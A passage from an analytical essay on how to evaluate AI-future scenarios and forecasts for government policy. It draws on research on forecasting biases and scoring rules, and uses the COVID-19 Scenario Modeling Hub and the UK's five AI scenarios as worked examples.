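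Decision-makers may also favor advisers who give narrow ranges. In *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects*, Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2019) found that when a team's best and worst cases were close together, decision-makers had more confidence in its expertise and became more likely to choose its boldest projects. Advisers who honestly give a wide range for AI could therefore lose influence to advisers who give a narrower one.

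### Probabilities that add up to 158%

Philip Tetlock tried scenario exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* by asking political experts to imagine ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterward, the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158%.

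The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Accuracy fell most among the specialists Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, tended to dismiss the strange possibilities and so avoided the error.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had explained how this can happen in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge a possibility by comparing the support that comes to mind for it with the support for its alternative. If *s*(*A*) and *s*(*B*) are those amounts of support, the judged probability of *A* is

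*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

People find less support for a vague description such as "anything else" than for a list of the specific things it covers. Suppose three outcomes should each get a support of 1. When someone judges the first, the other two should get a total support of 2, but they might get only 1.2 when lumped together. The judged probability of the first outcome is then 1/(1 + 1.2), or 45%, instead of 33%. If the same thing happens for each outcome, the three probabilities add up to 136%.

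Describing a possibility in more detail tends to make it seem more likely, which psychologists call the *unpacking effect*. An official who gives the rapid regime an 8% chance might read five stories about how it could arrive, raise the figure to 12% and decide to prepare, without seeing any new evidence about AI. The increase is sometimes justified, because the official had overlooked a real possibility. But the effect also occurs when people already knew about all the possibilities.

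A related error is the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested it on participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second, even though every future that fits the second description also fits the first. An invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the story easier to believe.

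Scenario exercises encourage both the conjunction fallacy, which makes each detailed story seem too likely, and unpacking, in which people split the future into many such stories and judge the probability of each separately. Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring Tetlock's totals down to 100%, but it would not correct the probabilities that had risen too much relative to the others.

Survey designers can require answers that add up to 100%, as the LEAP panel does for the Technological Richter Scale. This makes the answers consistent but may leave them biased. The psychologists Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found in 2005 that people tend to give each listed class an equal share of the probability, so a designer can raise the total for rapid progress by splitting it into more classes. Splitting the classes would not affect Blackwell's ideal decision-maker in this way.

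Tversky and Koehler found that people's probabilities add up to 100% when there are only two possibilities. A government with one yes-or-no choice could therefore ask forecasters to assign probabilities to just two classes of AI futures, though a vivid list of examples of one class would still influence their answers.

### Training in scenarios or in probability

Training may reduce some of these errors. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people in the first year of the IARPA tournament to 45 minutes of scenario training, 45 minutes of probability training or no training. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught people to start from similar past cases and average several estimates.

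Scenario training improved forecast accuracy compared with no training, and probability training improved it more. The table gives average Brier scores, which run from 0 to 2, for people working alone and in teams on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | Period | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | First week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
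| Alone | Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| In teams | First week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams | Middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

In the first week a question was open, scenario training helped almost as much as probability training. By halfway through the question's duration, the benefit of scenario training had disappeared, while most of the benefit of probability training remained. This may be because imagining more futures helps most when forecasters have little news to go on, as is usual with long-range AI questions. But the researchers measured accuracy on short-range questions and did not test whether either kind of training led to better decisions.

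### From experiments to AI policy

Almost everyone in these experiments decided alone, on a problem someone else had defined, and would not be affected by the result. The study by Phadnis and colleagues came closest to a real decision, but its experts were not accountable for their advice and used the scenarios only once. When Phadnis and colleagues searched the earlier literature, they found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students.

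A minister preparing for AI also has to deal with departments competing for money, companies lobbying, and the risk that a sensible plan loses out to a more popular one. *Looking back on looking forward*, a literature review for the European Environment Agency, found that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy if the organisation doesn't know how to use them or key people don't support them. An experiment with students could show that scenarios improve a recommendation, but not that anyone would follow it.

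Judging methods by the results of real decisions is no easier. Phadnis and colleagues mention a study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful firms may have more money to spend on planners. Too many other things affect how one decision turns out, so researchers would need a large trial. If scenarios raised the share of good choices from 50% to 65%, they would need about 170 decision-makers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could recruit that many officials, but there are too few governments to run a trial of that size on governments themselves.

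None of these experiments tested regime classification either. Its supporters can cite Blackwell's result if knowing a threshold would change what a government does, but they have no evidence that officials who learn about thresholds choose better than officials who see a forecast or a set of scenarios. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving officials the same imaginary AI decision with different kinds of briefing. They could include cases where choosing a robust policy means giving up a lot and cases where it means giving up almost nothing.

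There is some evidence, though thin, that AI forecasts and scenarios have influenced real decisions. In the clearest case, Holden Karnofsky, who then led the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and gave this as one reason to make AI risk a major priority. The organisation later spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the subject. A lower bound was enough for that decision, as in the example where every credible probability was above the break-even point. But Karnofsky had other reasons, including the scarcity of other funders, and nobody knows what the organisation would have done if the estimate had been 3%.

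Officials have read AI scenarios and used them in planning. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027", and Britain's health department tested its strategies against three of the government's scenarios. Neither example shows that the scenarios changed anyone's decision. To find out whether scenarios or forecasts do, departments could write down their preferred option, and the probability at which they would abandon it, before reading either. If the preferred option then changed, they would have a record of what changed it.

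## How to score a classification that predicts nothing

Departments that record what changed their minds can learn whether a set of scenarios influenced them, but not whether the set was good. The Brier score often doesn't help, because it needs probabilities and scenarios often come without them. If each of five classes can have any probability from 0 to 1, the set's score could be anywhere from 0 to 2, the full range.

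Scores for ranges of probabilities have a similar weakness. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines forecasters who give ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. For example, someone who gives each of ten events a 10% to 30% chance is calibrated if one, two or three of them happen. But someone who gives every event a 0% to 100% chance is calibrated whatever happens.

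A classification without probabilities can still fail. Judges may be unable to tell which class a future belongs to. The classes may leave out what happened, or include it only because they include almost everything. They may be unrelated to the outcomes people care about. Forecasters who use the classes may also do no better than if they had given each one the same probability.

### Can judges agree on the class?

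To test whether people can apply a classification, researchers can ask two judges to sort the same cases separately. The share of cases on which they agree is misleading, because judges who mostly use one class will often agree by luck. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called *Cohen's kappa*:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa is 1 if two judges always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose two judges sort 100 short descriptions of AI progress into "slow", "moderate" and "rapid", and agree on 76. If each judge uses the three classes equally often, chance agreement is 33% and kappa is 0.64. If each calls 80 of the cases slow, 10 moderate and 10 rapid, they would often agree on "slow" by chance. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66%, and kappa is 0.29.

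The real 2030 will provide only one case, so the judges have to practise on others, such as past years or invented futures. This lets researchers run the test before they publish the classes and rewrite any that confuse people.

The UK's five AI scenarios would probably do badly if judges had to name the one that happened, because the Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of all five and to move from one to another. Judges could more easily score each of the six axes from 1 to 5, but the table that defines the axes describes only the two ends, so each judge would have to decide what a 3 for security looks like. A weighted version of kappa could measure how well the judges agree, counting a disagreement between 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 1 and 5.

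Judges may also agree about each field of AI but disagree about AI as a whole, as LEAP's panelists might if they voted on its scenarios today. Classifying the fields separately would solve this, as would deciding in advance how much each one counts.

High agreement among judges doesn't make a classification useful. For example, judges would agree almost perfectly on whether a model was released in an odd or even year.

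### Coverage and what it costs

The five UK scenarios include scores of 1 and 5 on each of the six axes. Any outcome on the scale therefore falls within the set's range, so the set can't fail a test that checks one axis at a time. A fair test of coverage also has to measure how wide a range of outcomes the set allows.

*Scenario discovery* is the step in robust decision making where analysts describe the futures in which a plan fails. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out two measures of such a description in 2010. *Coverage* is the share of all the futures in which the plan fails that fit the description. This is narrower than the usual meaning of "coverage", because it counts only those futures. *Density* is the share of the futures fitting the description in which the plan fails.

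Suppose a scheme to support displaced workers fails in 100 of 1,000 simulated futures.

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any future | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Job losses peak within six months | 300 | 90 | 90% | 30% |
| Job losses peak within six months and expanding the scheme takes over nine months | 150 | 80 | 80% | 53% |
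| Both of these, and tax revenue falls | 70 | 60 | 60% | 86% |

Each added condition raises density and lowers coverage. Officials looking for a warning sign might choose the third description, and officials who must not miss a failure might choose the second. Bryant and Lempert also counted the conditions, because people find short descriptions easier to use. The 53% depends on which futures the analysts chose to simulate, so it isn't a probability of failure in the real world.

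For real outcomes, a simple rule gives less credit for keeping more classes. Someone who keeps *m* classes scores 1/*m* if one of them turns out to be right, and zero otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that exactly one of the five UK scenarios will come true. The health department that tested its strategies against three of them would score 1/3 if one of those three came true. A department that kept all five would score 1/5 whatever happened.

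This rule is harsh on caution. Keeping all five classes never excludes the truth, yet it earns a fifth of a point, the same average as picking one class at random, which is wrong four times out of five. Marco Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá therefore suggested in 2012 giving cautious answers more credit, such as 0.65 or 0.8 instead of 0.5 for keeping two classes.

The 1/*m* rule also gives people a reason to sound surer than they are. Suppose an analyst gives five classes probabilities of 40%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Their expected score is 0.40 if they name only the first class, and (0.40 + 0.30)/2, or 0.35, if they name the first two. Adding a less likely class always lowers the average, so naming one class is always best. If a correct pair earned 0.8 instead of 0.5, the expected score for naming two would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and naming two would be better. The 1/*m* rule is adequate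 for comparing sets that people wrote without knowing about it, but it is a poor way to reward people for writing future sets.

If a set gives numerical ranges, judges can use the *interval score*. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) explains how researchers used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to decide which models to trust. The penalty for a range from *l* to *u* is its width, *u* − *l*, plus 2/α times how far the outcome falls outside it. Here α is how often the range is supposed to miss, so it is 0.2 for an 80% range.

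Suppose one set of scenarios gives an 80% range of 4% to 9% for unemployment in 2030, and another gives an 80% range of 4% to 6%. If unemployment is 5%, the penalties are just the widths of the ranges, 5 and 2, so the narrower set scores better. If it is 7%, the first set's penalty is still 5, but the second's is 2 + 10 × 1, or 12. This score balances width and accuracy fairly, but it works only if the writers say how often their ranges should be right, which is a probability they may have hoped to avoid giving.

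### Do the classes explain differences in outcomes?

If a classification matters, cases in the same class should turn out more alike than cases in different classes. Researchers can measure this with the *between-class share of variance*, which is the variance of the class averages divided by the total variance. It is 100% if every case matches its class average and 0% if all the class averages are the same.

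The world will have only one 2030, so researchers have to use countries, industries or years as their cases. Suppose they sort 30 industries into three equal classes by how they use AI, and employment changes by an average of −8%, −2% and +1% in the three classes. The overall average is −3%, and the class averages differ from it by 5, 1 and 4 percentage points, so the variance between classes is (25 + 1 + 16)/3, or 14. If the variance within each class is 36, the total variance is 50 and the classes explain 28% of it.

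Even meaningless classes explain some of the variation in outcomes. If researchers sort *n* cases into *k* classes at random, the expected share of variation explained is (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1). For 30 industries, that is 7% with three classes and 48% with 15. Researchers should therefore subtract the share expected by chance or, better, test the classes on industries they didn't use when drawing them up.

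A high share also doesn't show a threshold between regimes. Suppose job losses rise in a straight line with the use of AI, and industries are spread evenly along it. Cutting the line into *k* equal bands explains 1 − 1/*k*² of the variance, which is 89% for three bands and 96% for five, although the trend doesn't change at any boundary. Someone who claims to have found regimes should first fit the straight line, then show that the classes explain some of the remaining variance.

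The same calculation can show the assumptions behind a scenario set. The Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios into three technological trajectories, pairing Slow Burn with Open Frontier and Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy, and leaving Take-Off on its own. The table shows how much of the variation in the scenarios' other scores the trajectories explain.

| Axis | Share explained by trajectory |
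|---|---|
| Security | 77% |
| Adoption | 73% |
| Job displacement | 60% |
| Breadth of access | 55% |
| Global cooperation | 24% |

Random groups of the same sizes would explain 50% of the variation on average, so knowing the trajectory is little help in predicting jobs and no use in predicting cooperation. These are five invented futures, so the result isn't evidence about the world. But it does show that this set would be a poor guide for a labour ministry that knew only the pace of AI progress. The economists surveyed about slow, moderate and rapid progress expected an even weaker link between the pace of AI and economic growth.

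### Forecasting better than equal weights

A classification might also help people forecast. Someone who knows nothing can give each of five classes a 20% chance. Their Brier score is 0.8² + 4 × 0.2², or 0.8, and their logarithmic score is 1.61, whichever class occurs. A forecaster who gives 40% to the class that occurs and 15% to each of the others scores 0.45 and 0.92, a clear improvement on both measures. Survey respondents have to estimate the probability of each class, not the share of a panel that will vote for it.

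One success proves little. If the forecaster's 40% and 15% are the true chances, their average advantage in the logarithmic score is only about 0.10 per case, so it would take about 85 cases for the advantage to reach two standard errors. A panel that reclassified AI progress once a year would need about 85 years. Classifying ten countries or fields each year would be faster, but the results would be correlated, so each would count for less than a full case.

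Equal weights can also be too easy to beat. In Hamilton's model of recessions, an expansion had roughly a 90% chance of continuing into the next quarter. A forecaster who had no idea when the next recession would start could give that probability in every quarter of an expansion and average a logarithmic score of about 0.33 (lower is better), compared with 0.69 for equal weights on two classes. For regimes that tend to last, forecasters should have to beat a baseline that gives the current regime its usual chance of continuing.

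Beating either baseline shows that the forecasters are skilled, but they might have done as well without the classification. Researchers could test this by giving the classification to a randomly chosen half of a panel and asking everyone the same questions about jobs, revenue or accidents. If that half were more accurate, it would show that the classification helped.

### Why no single score rewards an honest range

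Many people who leave out probabilities do so because they don't have precise ones. They might be willing to say that rapid progress has a chance of between 20% and 60%, and a score that rewarded them for saying exactly that would be useful. But in 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous, single-number score is strictly proper for ranges of probabilities, which means that no such score always gives the honest range a better expected result than any other answer.

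Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) give a version of the theorem in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. They call a score proper if reporting a range honestly is expected to do at least as well as any other answer, whichever probability in the range is correct. A short argument shows why no such score can be strictly proper.

1. Someone who knows nothing about an event has an honest range of 0 to 100%.
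2. That range includes certainty that the event will happen and certainty that it won't. The answer "0 to 100%" must therefore score at least as well as any other answer in both cases.
3. Someone who believes the chance is exactly 70% can also answer "0 to 100%", and will score at least as well as if they had said 70%.
4. But a strictly proper score would have to give this person a better expected score for saying 70%.

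The third and fourth steps contradict each other. If the score only has to be proper, every answer must get the same score, which makes the score useless. A judge can avoid this only by giving up the guarantee of honesty, and then someone with a wide range may score better by stating a narrower one, as under the 1/*m* rule.

The theorem means that anyone who wants to rank scenario sets by a single number, and to reward writers for being exactly as vague as their evidence, will have to compromise. It doesn't affect the Brier score for people with precise probabilities, or the interval score, which a forecaster with one precise distribution minimises by stating the right points on it. A judge can also still report coverage and breadth as two separate numbers.

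Researchers disagree about what to give up. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, would drop the requirement that a rational person find every belief but their own irrational. If Jules thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and Jim thinks it is 0.901, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler see no reason why either should call the other irrational. They would accept scores that allow other beliefs to tie with a person's own for best. This is sensible as philosophy, but it doesn't solve the original problem, because a forecaster who can give a different answer without expecting a worse score has no incentive to be honest.

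Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that we can evaluate a range only in relation to data and a decision. They assume that the user chooses the action that does best under the worst probability in the range, and they score the range by the resulting loss. For the minister who can spend £10 million to prevent a loss of £100 million, ranges of 5% to 30% and 20% to 60% would both lead to preparing, so they get the same score. A range of 5% to 8% would lead to waiting, and would score very well or very badly depending on whether the loss occurs. The approach suits a ministry with a known decision, but they found that the range with the best score need not be calibrated, so a reader with a different decision shouldn't rely on that range.

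Singh and colleagues get around the theorem by adding randomness. The forecaster receives a share of what the decision-maker gains, so they care how the decision-maker will turn the range into a choice. If they know the minister will average the two ends, reporting 20% to 60% is no better than reporting 40%. If the minister instead draws the weights on the two ends at random after receiving the forecast, the forecaster has to get both ends right, because either might count more. Singh and colleagues proved that a score of this kind can be strictly proper, provided that every set of weights is possible and each probability leads to a different best action, which can't happen if the minister has only two actions.

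Three of the people who proved the original theorem have since helped to find another way to elicit a set of probabilities. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) keeps an ordinary score such as Brier but asks for every forecast a person considers acceptable, not just one. If people accept exactly those forecasts that are best under some probability they take seriously, their answers reveal the whole set.

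The same paper shows that when someone with a range of probabilities must give a single number, the scoring rule can change their answer. If their range is 20% to 60% and they want the best worst-case score, they will answer 50% under the Brier score, because that guarantees a score of 0.25 whatever happens. Under another strictly proper score that the paper describes, they would answer about 58%. With a range of 5% to 30%, they would answer 30% under either score. In AI surveys that require a single number, cautious experts' answers could therefore depend partly on how the organisers planned to score them.

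None of these replies helps when writers refuse to give even a range, because "each of these is possible" is the same answer as "0 to 100%". Judges then have to test the classes themselves and whatever the writers say would follow from each one.

### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The best practical example of such a test comes from epidemiology. In December 2020, American researchers set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub to project the pandemic months ahead, further than ordinary forecasts could reach. It released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. Nearly every round had two uncertain factors, such as how many people would get vaccinated and how easily a new variant would spread. Each factor had two levels, which gave four scenarios. Between four and nine teams made probabilistic projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario,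 and the hub combined their results.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (2023) separately evaluates two possible causes of a bad projection. The scenario may have assumed the wrong conditions, or the models may have been wrong about what those conditions would lead to.

1. They checked whether the true value of each uncertain factor fell between the two levels in the scenarios. They could find suitable data for 19 of the 28 factors, and 14 of the 19 passed.
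2. They looked for events that nobody had allowed for. If a variant missing from the scenarios came to cause more than half of US infections, they excluded all later weeks of that round, which removed 79 of 400 weeks.
3. For the remaining weeks, they picked the scenario whose assumptions had been closest to what happened. If they couldn't choose between two, they gave them equal weight.
4. They compared only those projections with the actual numbers of cases, admissions and deaths.

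Unexpected variants disrupted seven of the 14 rounds. The scenarios lasted 22 weeks on average before this happened, with a median of 16. So a hospital planner could reasonably have used them for a few months, but not for the full year that some of them covered.

When the assumptions held, the projections were useful, but their ranges were too narrow. The hub's 95% ranges contained 79% of the actual figures for cases, 80% for hospital admissions and 78% for deaths, so they missed about four times as often as they should have. Individual teams' ranges typically contained only 40% to 42%. Combining the teams' results in a way that preserved their disagreements corrected much of this overconfidence.

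The evaluators also compared the projections with alternatives by averaging interval scores across ranges of many widths. The hub's penalty was 46% lower for cases and 58% lower for deaths than that of a model that assumed no change. Forecasts made only four weeks ahead did better than the hub, which is unsurprising because they usually had newer data. The hub was weakest when the disease was increasing, which is when projections mattered most, and it correctly identified only 24% of those periods.

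Judging the assumptions and the models separately revealed errors that a single score would have hidden. In the summer of 2021, the scenarios were right about how easily the Delta variant spread, but the models badly misjudged the timing and size of the wave. Vaccine protection wore off faster than expected and people changed their behaviour, so better scenarios would not have fixed the problem. In the first Omicron wave, both the assumptions and the projections were good. In the last round, both vaccination assumptions were too high, but the projections still did well.

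That last result suggests that some projections were right for the wrong reasons. If scenarios matter, projections from those closest to what happened should be the most accurate, as long as no unexpected variant has arrived. This was true in only 24 of 42 comparisons.

Picking the closest scenario afterwards favours scenarios over ordinary forecasts, which get only one attempt. The first step doesn't penalise levels that are far apart, so writers could pass it by choosing extremes. The evaluators suggest that running the models again with the conditions that actually occurred would test them better. They did not try to measure whether the projections led to better decisions, although officials used some of the projections when deciding who should be offered booster vaccines.

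AI researchers could copy most of this. They could publish four scenarios for the coming year, combining two levels of growth in computing power with two rates of AI adoption by firms, and give ranges for revenue and employment in each. A year later they could check the levels and the ranges separately, then start again. They would learn more slowly than the hub, which had weekly figures for every state, because most economic effects of AI appear in quarterly or annual data.

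### An invented 2030

The UK scenarios have numerical scores on six axes instead of projections with ranges, which allows a different test. In 2030, judges could score the real world on the same axes and measure its distance from the nearest scenario. The simplest measure of distance is the sum of the gaps on the six axes. The table gives this sum for two invented outcomes.

| | Capability | Breadth of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation | Nearest scenario | Distance |
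|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Take-Off | 7 |
| Outcome 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Transformation Economy | 4 |

In the first outcome, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, but firms are slow to use it and few people lose their jobs. Take-Off matches this outcome on capability and access, but differs by two points on security, one on adoption, three on jobs and one on cooperation. In the second outcome, AI progresses steadily and many firms use it.

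A distance of 7 means little without a baseline, such as sets of five scenarios drawn at random, with every score from 1 to 5 equally likely on every axis. For the first outcome, 68% of random sets contain a scenario closer than 7, and another 19% tie. For the second, only 10% contain one closer than 4, and another 17% tie. So the office's experts would have done worse than most random sets on the first outcome and better than most on the second.

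The office could also have made a claim that might turn out false, such as that the outcome would be within three points of one of its scenarios. Six axes with five possible scores each allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and only 914 of them, about 6%, are that close to a scenario. Being right would therefore have been impressive, but the claim would have been wrong for both invented outcomes.

This test is seriously flawed because it favours dull scenarios. A single scenario that scores 3 on every axis is 5 points from the first outcome and 4 from the second, so it beats the whole UK set in one case and ties with it in the other. But it would be almost useless for finding out how a policy copes with extremes, which is the set's main purpose. Judges could restrict the comparison to sets that are equally spread out, but they would then have to decide how much spread is right.

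Random sets are also an imperfect comparison because many include combinations that make little sense, such as very limited adoption with enormous job losses. Removing those combinations would make the random sets harder for the office to beat, but somebody would have to choose which to remove.

The distance gives all six axes equal weight and counts a step from 1 to 2 the same as a step from 4 to 5. For a labour ministry, the first outcome is much closer to Augmented Growth, which has the same score for job displacement, than to Take-Off, in which unemployment rises above recession levels. The ministry should therefore give more weight to the axes that affect its own choices, and fix the weights before 2030 so that nobody can choose them to make the set look good once the outcome is known.

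Some important events don't appear on the axes. Slow Burn includes a fall in the AI market in 2028 that temporarily reduces economic growth. If that happened, a finance ministry might find the scenario very useful even if most of its scores were wrong. The scale also stops at what seemed plausible in June 2026, so an AI far beyond the top of the capability axis would still get a 5.

The result also depends on the judges. If two judges differ by one point on every axis, their distances to the same scenario can differ by as much as six, twice the gap between the two invented outcomes. The office could measure how much judges disagree now by asking several people to score the world of 2026 separately.
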